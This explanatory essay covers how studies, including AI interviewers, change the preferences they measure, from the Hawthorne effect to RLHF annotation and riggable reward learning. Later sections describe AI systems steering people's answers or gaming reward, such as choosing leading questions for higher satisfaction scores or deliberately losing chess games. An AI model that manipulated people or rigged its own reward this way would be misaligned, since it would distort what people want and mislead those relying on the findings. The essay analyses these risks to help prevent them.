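# How AI systems can study people's preferences without changing them

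## What it means for a study to change the people it studies

Reactivity is any change in people's answers, behaviour or preferences that happens because someone is studying them. Psychologists and survey researchers have worried about it for more than a century, mostly in studies that used human interviewers and printed questionnaires. AI systems now do a growing part of this work by interviewing people about what they want, asking them survey questions and inferring their preferences from records of what they click or buy. People who commission these studies usually want to know what people are like when nobody is studying them, and reactivity can make that harder to learn.

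Suppose an AI system asks a woman how strongly she supports a charge for driving into the city centre, on a scale from 0 to 10, and she answers 7. It asks her why. She talks about cleaner air, and then about her brother, who drives to a night shift at an hour when no buses run. The system repeats the first question and she answers 5.

She may want the same thing as before but have distorted one of her answers, which is called report bias. Perhaps the "why" sounded sceptical and she softened her support to be agreeable, or perhaps 7 was the polite answer and 5 the honest one. Alternatively, thinking about her brother may have changed her mind, and next month she will still want a lower charge or none. That would be preference change, a change in what a person wants that lasts beyond the answer. Her answers may also differ by chance. People often give slightly different numbers when they answer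 the same question twice, because they have no exact number in mind.

Two answers from one conversation are not enough to tell which of these happened. Report bias depends on the audience, so a study can test for it by letting her answer anonymously or to someone else, or by looking at something she does when she thinks nobody is recording it, such as signing a petition. If her support returns to 7, she was probably adjusting her answer. If her preference changed, her new answer should hold with a different audience and some weeks later. Ordinary instability can be measured in people who answered twice without being asked "why" in between. If their answers move by two points just as often, up as well as down, there is no reason to attribute her change to the "why". None of these checks is conclusive. A new interviewer brings new pressures, and a real change of mind that fades after two weeks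 will look like report bias in a follow-up after a month.

### The measurement effect

The measurement effect is the difference between how people are after a measurement and how they would have been without it. Y(1) is the woman's support for the charge next month if she has the interview, and Y(0) is her support if she does not. Her measurement effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can calculate it, because only one of the two quantities will ever exist. Her first answer can't substitute for Y(0), because it was already part of the interview and her opinion might have moved during the month anyway, for instance after a bus strike.

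Researchers can still estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) by flipping a coin to decide who gets the interview. The flip is unrelated to anyone's opinion, so without any interviews the two groups would have ended up roughly alike, and the gap between their average outcomes estimates the interview's average effect. That average can be zero even when the interview changes everyone, for example if it raises the outcome by two points for half the participants and lowers it by two points for the other half.

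The comparison group also has to be free of the thing being tested, which is hard to arrange. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial that the same researchers ran in 2015 to see whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms raised the uptake of flu vaccine. Uptake rose in both arms of the trial, while public health data indicated a decrease. The researchers suspected that the trial itself had caused the rise. If they were right, comparing the two arms could not have revealed this effect, since both were under study.

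Preferences are harder to measure without influencing people than votes or purchases, which researchers can read from records. To learn someone's attitude, they generally have to ask. Even the comparison group, which had no earlier interview, must then answer a question at the end, so comparing the groups shows the effect of the earlier interview but not of the final question. Some study designs address parts of this problem.

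### Being watched, guessing the purpose, facing an interviewer

The best-known form of reactivity is the Hawthorne effect, which now means a change in behaviour that results from knowing one is being studied. It is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, near Chicago, where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933. In the usual telling, output rose every time the researchers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

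The Hawthorne lighting story is mostly wrong. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered the lighting data, which people had thought destroyed, and called the famous patterns "entirely fictional". Part of the explanation is that the researchers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured output on Mondays, when output was always higher than on other days (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). Levitt and List also report weak evidence of some effect, in a passage quoted by the academic blog Organizations and Markets in *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009). Output ran higher while experiments were under way, and it responded more to the experimenters' changes of light than to natural ones.

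Despite doubts about the original factory studies, later research has found some evidence that being studied changes people's behaviour. In an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, which *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* summarises, a random sample of households received five postcards informing and then reminding them that they were in a study of electricity use. They used 2.7% less electricity. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, reviewed 19 studies designed to test for such effects, 12 of which found at least some statistically significant evidence. Pooling the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, meaning that the odds of the behaviour were about 17% higher among people under study. For answering questions alone, the odds ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval whose lower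 limit was 1.00, which means no effect. The studies differed so much in what they did to people that the reviewers doubted there was a single Hawthorne effect. In a companion article, *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) suggested using the broader term "research participation effects" instead.

Participants may react to what they think a study is for, as well as to being studied. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that participants use to work out an experiment's purpose, which they then adjust to. He had given people huge stacks of pointless additions and told them to tear up each finished sheet. They kept going for hours, apparently because they assumed that an experiment must have a point. Later psychologists noticed that some participants try to confirm the hypothesis they think they have spotted,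 some try to disprove it, and others mainly want to look good. So a researcher who knows that participants have guessed the purpose still doesn't know which way their answers are biased. In the interview about the driving charge, the word "why" is such a cue, which the woman could take as interest or as doubt.

Interviewer effects come from the person asking the questions. In 1988, Barbara Anderson, Brian Silver and Paul Abramson reported that Black respondents to American election surveys were more likely to vote if their pre-election interviewer had been Black rather than white. Darren Davis and Brian Silver later found that Black respondents answered fewer factual questions about politics correctly when the interviewer was white. The interviewer's race was associated with what people did and how much they appeared to know, as well as the opinions they were willing to voice.

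### The mere-measurement effect

A question can change people's behaviour even when they have no observer or interviewer to please. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it, which they called the mere-measurement effect. The study covered more than 40,000 people. According to Levav and Fitzsimons (2006), in *When Questions Change Behavior*, a question about buying a car raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker in people who already had experience with the product.

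In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman showed that people overestimate how likely they are to do socially desirable things, and that making the prediction then makes them more likely to do them. He called such errors self-erasing. A prediction that starts as report bias can become accurate because the person made it. When this happens, the usual check on a survey, comparing what respondents said with what they later did, makes the survey look better than it is.

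Changed behaviour need not mean a changed preference, either. Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004), in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, had 285 students read about five Canadian candy bars not sold in American shops, rate them, and write a sentence or two explaining their feelings about one of them. Some students were also asked how likely they would be to try a Canadian candy bar, while a control group was not. At the end, everyone picked a bar to keep. The general question made students more likely to pick bars they already liked and less likely to pick bars they disliked, when those attitudes were easy to recall. On this account, the question brings an existing attitude to mind, so that it weighs more in the next choice, without changing the attitude itself. However, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, found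 little support across the literature for this or the other leading explanations.

Estimates of this effect, which researchers now usually call the question-behaviour effect, have shrunk as the trials have got stricter. Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to put the average questioned person at about the 59th percentile of the unquestioned. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, included unpublished work and found a correlation of 0.137 over 104 studies, which is roughly the same size. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, looked only at randomised trials with health outcomes. They found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations over 43 comparisons and about 104,000 people. In the six preregistered trials,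 the estimate was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

That last figure deserves considerable weight, since Miles and colleagues also found signs that null results had gone unpublished. But it isn't conclusive, because one Scottish trial of a letter about bowel cancer screening supplied two thirds of the people in those six trials, and the 22 comparisons at low risk of bias, which overlap with the registered trials, still gave an effect of 0.07. Research on voting followed a similar pattern to research on health. An early study by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that asking people the day before an election whether they would vote raised their probability of voting by 25%. Nickerson and Rogers, however, found that asking people to predict whether they would vote "only marginally increased turnout", and that getting them to make a concrete plan had a larger effect.

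So a single standard questionnaire probably has very little effect on what most people do about their health. Results still vary widely between studies, and Spangenberg and colleagues found the largest average effect, a correlation of 0.230, where people answered on a computer. They tested each feature of the studies separately, so some other difference may explain the larger effect in the computer studies. Almost all of this research measures behaviour, so it mostly leaves open whether the questions changed what people wanted.

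### Why "observational" is a misleading word

The term "observational research" fits a survey less well than it fits a botanist's count of orchids, because answering a question can change what a person does later. Textbooks apply the term to most surveys and interviews because the researcher assigns nobody to a treatment. In a second experiment by Levav and Fitzsimons, 99 undergraduates took a ten-item "market research survey" in which only the last question varied. Some students rated how likely they were to eat fatty food in the coming week, others how likely they were not to eat it, and others how likely they were to avoid it. A control group answered about orange drinks. After an hour of unrelated tasks, each student chose between chocolate-chip cookies and rice cakes for a supposed taste test. In the control group, 92% took the cookies, compared with 65% of students asked the plain question,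 68% of those asked the "not" version, and 38% of those asked the "avoid" version.

The groups had only about 25 students each, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the design is still interesting. The experimenters varied one line in a consumer survey of the kind companies send out every day. An ordinary survey gives that line to everybody. With no untreated group for comparison, the analyst can't detect the line's effect and reads the results as a fact about the population.

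### When the researcher is an AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fixed questionnaires and human interviewers. An AI interviewer differs from both, and the most obvious difference is scale. Suppose each human interviewer shifts answers by some personal amount, and that these amounts vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of half a point. Spread the respondents over 50 interviewers and the shifts largely cancel: the error they leave in the survey's average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√50, about 0.07 points. If one model conducts every interview, nothing cancels. A lean of half a point stays in the average at its full size, however many thousands of people take part. It is also harder to notice, because survey researchers detect interviewer effects by comparing one interviewer's results with another's. Running several different models brings the comparison back, although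 models with similar training may well lean the same way. (Human interviewers can share a lean too, if they all had the same instructions.)

Survey organisations fix the wording of their questions partly so that every respondent gets the same treatment. An AI interviewer bases each question on the previous answer, so each respondent gets a different conversation. A randomised comparison can still estimate the average effect of this style of interviewing as a whole, but it can't identify which questions changed which people. Estimates from the question-behaviour literature carry over poorly to AI interviews because they come from people who answered a fixed list of questions. Experiments on AI interviewers have begun to provide more direct evidence.

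The last difference is that an AI interviewer may have other roles. Human interviewers seldom made the product they ask about, and they rarely decide what happens next. An AI assistant, however, may ask its own users whether they like it, which invites politeness and immediately reveals the purpose of the question. The same system may then choose what those users see, or its developer may train it on their answers and score it by how satisfied they later are. If a measurement effect leaves people wanting things that are easier to supply, the scores go up, and training can strengthen the way of asking that caused the effect, even if no one intended it.

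## Deciding which preference to measure and what counts as unchanged

The woman in the driving-charge interview may not have had a view about the charge before the AI system asked her. Many people have never thought about such a charge, but they make up a rating from 0 to 10 when an interviewer asks for one. A study can't leave a preference unchanged if the preference didn't exist until the study began. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want to measure, and what would count as leaving it unchanged, before they pick a method.

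### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that large parts of the American electorate had no real opinion even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. When interviewers asked, these people politely picked an answer, almost at random. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. Part of Converse's evidence was that people often changed their answers when interviewed again. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, give a typical example from 1980. In January and again in June, interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

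Other political scientists, including Christopher Achen, replied that people do have stable attitudes and that vague survey questions record them badly. If Achen is right, asking someone several times and averaging her answers gets closer to what she thinks, but this doesn't work if she is only guessing, as Converse argued.

Zaller and Feldman proposed a third explanation. They call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Chance partly determines which ones do, but recently used ones are more likely to. One teacher in their 1987 data emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

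Suppose someone holds six considerations in favour of the driving charge and four against, and answers from whichever one comes to mind first. She will support the charge 60% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, even though her mix of considerations hasn't changed. An interviewer can change the mix by giving her a new consideration, and that change may last. If the interviewer only reminds her of a consideration she already had, the effect will probably wear off.

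In the 1987 survey, a random half of the respondents answered each question and then said what had been on their minds. The other half had to say what each side of the issue brought to mind before answering. Between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with roughly 75% of the second. The second group had more prompts and so more chances to contradict themselves, which must explain part of the gap. Still, an AI interviewer that gets people to think aloud before they answer will probably bring out more of their considerations than a quick survey does. Their answers may be better considered but less like the ones they would give in a voting booth.

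This account doesn't fit every opinion. Zaller later conceded that the book version of his theory had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

### Preferences that depend on the method

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the safer and riskier bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one.

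The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen objections, including the possibility that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed an experiment to address them. The reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. Preference surveys rarely include any of these conditions.

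Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concluded from this research that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, at least when the options are complex or unfamiliar. In one study he describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference this way. A government that commissioned the study would get a different ranking depending on whether the researchers asked for choices or prices. Slovic and two colleagues suggested that researchers who ask people to value the environment should see themselves as architects who help build a defensible answer, not as archaeologists uncovering one. That advice suits a consultation, but it gives up on finding out what people wanted beforehand.

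### Telling the kinds of answer apart

AI developers depend on preference data of this sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people known as annotators compare or rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

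- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference and carries no information about values.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but depends on what the person noticed at the time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator who misread the task.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, although it may not be fully settled.

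Someone with a settled preference should give about the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can test for this by repeating an item later, rewording it, or reordering the options. Ghafouri and colleagues take a changed answer to a repeated item as a sign of a non-attitude, and a changed answer to a reworded item as a sign of a constructed preference. If the answer changes with the order of the options, the annotator may have been careless or may have fixed on whatever came first. They also suggest comparing a person's answers to different items about the same value.

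They tried the repetition test on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A person could reasonably see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

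These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent ratings, and they classified them partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They labeled all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes on that basis. The repetition test detected the instability, but the labels depended largely on how the researchers read the items.

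To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were. They judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

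Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so some of these gaps may be random instability in people's ratings. The gap between the reactor prompts looks like a wording effect, since one version scored about 15 points higher on average. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app had almost identical averages, although 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. The annotators' differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as random instability would produce.

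Dropping inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for about 11% of prompts, based on the details in the appendix, though Ghafouri and colleagues report 18.6%. They split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score and simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reversed the majority on 17 of 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two counts, but only the first measures the effect of dropping inconsistent annotators. The paper also claims that dropping them moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. That figure is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, and dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half as much.

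An 11% change would still matter to a developer who uses the verdicts to decide what a model refuses. The consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, so the disagreement doesn't simply average out. However, Li and colleagues had looked for prompts that people disagree about, where majorities flip easily. The inconsistency score is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who separates mild privacy problems from serious ones could therefore look less consistent than someone who condemns them all. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by this score would produce better models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different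 people.

Consistency tests also miss some problems. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while answering different questions. To detect this, researchers have to compare response patterns on each item across groups or ask people how they understood the wording. The tests also can't show that a preference existed before the study. Someone who forms a preference at the first question and sticks to it will look just as consistent as someone who has held it for ten years.

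### Unchanged compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the preference a person had before contact with the AI system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call this baseline very crude for systems that choose what people see online. People change their minds on their own, so an interview can influence someone by keeping her opinion from changing.

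A second baseline is how her preferences would have developed under a neutral policy, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to decide what to show or ask. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's users with people who could take in all the available content and fully controlled how their own tastes developed. No such people exist, so they use a recommender that picks items at random. Random recommendations can also change people, so calling them neutral is a choice. In an interview study, not interviewing someone is a more natural neutral policy. If researchers only want to know what the AI interviewer adds, they can give the comparison group a fixed questionnaire instead.

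The third baseline is the preference a person would have after reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. The interview that moved the woman from 7 to 5 may have brought her closer to this preference, because it reminded her of her brother's night shift. But someone has to decide what proper reflection involves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, not when they are calmly weighing things up. And if an AI system supplies the information and leads the reflection, it influences which preference the person reaches.

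The right baseline depends on what the finding is for. To forecast a referendum next month, a city needs to know what people will want if nobody interviews them. If it wants to set a charge that residents will still accept in five years, their considered preferences are probably more useful. People's preferences before contact are a useful starting point for tracking change, but they are rarely what anyone needs to know.

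### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the comparison with a neutral policy into a formula. Let θ(t) be a person's preferences at time t, π the policy the system actually follows, and π₀ the reference policy. The influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d( E[θ(t) | π], E[θ(t) | π₀] )

where E stands for the expected value and d for some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable if Δ(t) never exceeds a cap, δ, and if the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget, B.

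Suppose the reference policy is to hold no interview, and a city measures average support for the driving charge in two randomly chosen groups for three weeks. The figures are invented.

| Week | Interviewed | Not interviewed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 0.1 |

The distances add up to 1.1. With a budget of 1.5 and a cap of 0.5, the interview stays within the budget but breaks the cap in the first week. The city could shorten the interview or decide that the cap was too strict. Because the budget adds up distances over time, lasting changes count for more than brief ones. A shift of 0.1 that persisted for a year of weekly measurements would come to 5.2. The total also depends on how long the study runs and how often researchers measure, so a budget means little until both are fixed.

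Opposite changes can cancel out here too. The formula gives zero if an interview moves half the participants from 5 to 3 and the other half from 5 to 7. Kanwal and Tran suggest other distances for preferences that take the form of probability distributions. One of them, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly the average distance people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Applied to the distribution of opinion in the two groups, it would give 2 in this example. But it would not detect people swapping opinions with each other, because the distribution would stay the same.

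The formula makes the choices of budget, cap, distance and reference policy explicit, but Kanwal and Tran leave others to make and defend them. They suggest that the reference in education might be a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

### Changes people welcome

Any system that people interact with will affect them somehow, so nobody in this debate asks for zero influence. Carroll and colleagues propose identifying a few kinds of change that seem safe, using them as a cautious baseline, and treating large departures from them as suspect, because nobody can list all the good ways for a person to change. They accept that this will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and they don't want systems to try to freeze people's preferences. So far they have tested the approach only on simulated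 users.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that such proposals ignore what people think about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would change his preference a great deal and benefit him. Measuring distance from a baseline can't distinguish this case from one in which a system gets somebody hooked on something they wish they didn't want. Ashton and Franklin argue that to tell the two apart, the system has to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences.

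People also care how a change comes about. Someone might be happy to become more sceptical of the driving charge by learning about night-shift workers, but not through flattery or a misleading question. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. They consider a change permissible, rather than manipulative, if it fits both what the person wants to become and how they are willing to change. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see.

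But meta-preferences are hard to rely on. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change someone's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with apparent permission. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Researchers also have to ask about or infer meta-preferences, and people may construct them on the spot like any other preference.

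Both approaches have trouble with a man who forms his first opinion about the driving charge because a study asked him. He thinks for a minute and says 6, and a month later he still says 6. The study has influenced him compared with his earlier state, but the scale can't measure the distance between no opinion and 6. Treating "no opinion" as the midpoint of 5 would make the change look like one point, which seems wrong for someone who has gone from no opinion to a lasting one. Comparing him with the neutral course may not settle how much the study changed him either, because if the charge becomes a big local issue, he would have formed some opinion anyway, perhaps a different one.

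If the researchers ask whether he minds having formed an opinion, he will probably say no. But he will be answering as someone who already has the opinion, and he may never have considered the question before. Asking him beforehand whether he wants to think about the charge is more informative, although it also draws his attention to the subject.

The meta-preference view is better for judging whether the study wronged him. If he agreed to take part and nobody pushed him towards 6, he seems to have little to complain about. But his consent doesn't make his answer representative of people who were never asked. In a forecast of what the city's residents want, his 6 is an error even if he is delighted with it, and in that case the cautious side is right to care about distance from the baseline. Before asking for a number, the researchers should find out whether he already has a view, and they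 should report newly formed opinions separately from older ones.

### The least contact that can answer the question

It therefore makes sense to study people with as little contact as the question allows. Existing behavioural logs require the least contact because they involve no new questions. They show what people did when something was at stake for them, and an AI system can read millions of them without suggesting anything to anyone. But they record only choices among the options people had. Toll records might show how many drivers pay to use a bridge, but not whether they think the toll is fair, and they can't cover a charge that doesn't exist yet. Collecting logs can also intrude on people's privacy, even though nobody speaks to them.

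A survey can ask about things that people haven't had the chance to choose. Everyone gets the same wording, and researchers can offer a "no opinion" option and repeat a few items to check whether answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. But people may answer without having an opinion, or form a preference only when asked. The survey may also influence what they do later, as in the experiments on buying intentions, and its wording can bias their answers, which researchers can test by experiment.

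Conversation lets an AI interviewer discover things the other methods miss, for example that two people mean different things by "fair", or that a woman's support for the charge depends on whether the night buses run. If the city wants considered preferences, it may need these conversations because they get people to think. But each follow-up question brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out, and the interviewer chooses which ones to pursue. It makes sense to record a first answer before asking any "why", so that the researchers have one the discussion hasn't influenced.

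The city can use different methods for different people. It could start with toll records from a similar scheme elsewhere, survey a random sample of residents about its own plan, and interview a small random part of that sample to learn the reasons for their answers. Most participants would then never be interviewed, and the city could estimate public support from answers people gave before any interview.

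## Removing the AI's incentive to steer the answers

Suppose the city has one AI system interview residents about the driving charge and then design the scheme, and scores the system by how satisfied those residents say they are a year later. Many residents have no settled view, so the system's follow-up questions affect what they end up wanting. Those who talk about cost tend to leave wanting a lower charge, which the city can grant quickly, while those who talk about getting home late tend to leave wanting night buses, which take years to arrange. If the first group later rates the scheme 9 out of 10 and the second rates it 4, the system gets a higher score by asking about cost.

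A system can learn to steer people's answers without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the system try many actions and adjusts it so that actions followed by high scores become more common, which here would include asking about cost. The system has an incentive to steer because steering earns a higher score, even if it has no motive in any human sense.

### A child choosing a career

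Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out mathematically when a learner can gain in this way. Their learner, or agent, takes actions and makes observations, and the complete record of both is a history, h. A reward function, R, gives each history a score. Usually a programmer writes R. Here the agent has to find out from people which R is the right one, while it is already trying to score well. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the history:

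P(R | h)

In an interview study, h would be the transcript and each R would be one account of what the resident wants.

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child is rewarded for being a banker, which is easy and worth 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child is rewarded for being a doctor, which is hard and worth only 1. Whether the child can exploit this difference depends on what it already believes about its parents.

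Suppose it knows that they agree, but not on which career. Asking either one reveals a fact that was settled before the child spoke. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, the agent's conclusions must come from its beliefs about which possible world, μ, it lives in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over all possible worlds. By asking questions, the agent can change P(μ | h), which is how much it knows, but not P(R | μ), which defines the right reward function in each world.

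Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other would say. The child expects "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the result towards the easier career. This makes the process unriggable. For every policy π the agent might follow,

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h)

has to come out the same, where the sum runs over all histories. The same must hold from any later point in the conversation. But the process is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on whom it happens to ask, and no earlier fact settles which career is right.

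Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The process is now riggable. The child asks its mother and gets a reward of 10, but it learns nothing, because it picked its career by picking whom to ask. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by one point in either career, since 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never wastes reward like this, and that any riggable process would lead to such waste under some relabelling of its reward functions.

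They also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, where an agent had to walk to a parent to ask and lost 0.1 points per step. One agent was given the information that its mother would say "banker". It still walked over to ask her, because only an answer it had received could change its reward function, and it scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. Another was given the information that both parents would say "doctor", and it avoided them both. Until it asked, its rule treated the two careers as equally likely, so it went for the money, with an expected reward of 4.9 under that rule but only −0.1 under the reward function that either parent's answer would have produced.

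Both behaviours would be easy to miss in an interview study, because each question in the transcript could look fair. A system might ask a question whose answer it can already predict, in order to record a convenient reply, or it might never raise a subject that would produce an inconvenient reply.

### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues give an example from chess. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

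A badly worded survey question can have the same effect. Suppose half of residents support the charge, but a confusing double negative makes every supporter answer "no" and every opponent answer "yes". The survey would still show 50% support, but it would be wrong about every person. If a city used the answers to decide which neighbourhoods should get the charge first, it would pick the ones where opposition is strongest.

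A theorem shows that any unriggable process can be turned into an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the construction can require odd reward functions. In the career example, when both parents would say "banker", the new process gives the child one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. Neither parent asked for that, so the theorem is little help to someone who wants to know what the parents think.

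### A check to make before asking

Researchers can check whether a learning process is unriggable by testing whether the conclusion the AI should expect to reach, before it asks anything, is the same whichever question it chooses. An individual answer can still change the estimate a lot. But if the AI can predict that one question will raise the estimate on average, it can push the result upwards by choosing that question.

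Suppose an AI interviewer thinks a resident has a 60% chance of supporting the charge. It raises this estimate to 90% after a "yes" and lowers it to 15% after a "no". It expects a "yes" 60% of the time if it asks a neutral question and 80% of the time if it asks a leading one.

| Question | Calculation | Expected conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% | 60% |
| Leading | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15% | 75% |

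The interviewer can therefore add 15 points of support by choosing the leading question. If people give the extra "yes" answers only out of politeness, a better rule for interpreting the answers solves the problem. After the leading question, a "yes" might count as 72% and a "no" as 12%, which brings the expected conclusion back to 60%.

Reinterpreting the answers doesn't help if the leading question changes people's minds. Then 75% may be an accurate figure for support after the interview, but the interviewer produced some of that support. It is the wrong figure for a city that wants to know what residents would have thought without the interview.

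Researchers can run this check without trusting the system's own forecasts by randomly assigning residents one of two versions of a question and comparing the average conclusions. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, whoever chooses the question can affect the result. The double-negative question would pass this test, though, so researchers also need to check individual conclusions against other information about the same people, such as whether they signed a petition against the charge.

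### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward function to something the agent can't affect. In their example, someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward was written on a note in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't change. If the instruction refers to the note that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write that note itself. The instruction could also refer to the note someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent may still write its own note, but doing so won't tell it anything about the note that would otherwise have been there.

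The same approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers pick a default policy, π₀, and define the right reward function in each world by what the agent would have learned from following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

In the grid experiments, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would have said. An agent with this rule no longer gained by avoiding her, or by asking the father just because he was closer. When the parents' answers were independent, an agent without the rule asked the father and expected to earn 5.2. It earned an average of 2.45 when judged by the mother's answers, while the agent with the rule expected to earn 5.0.

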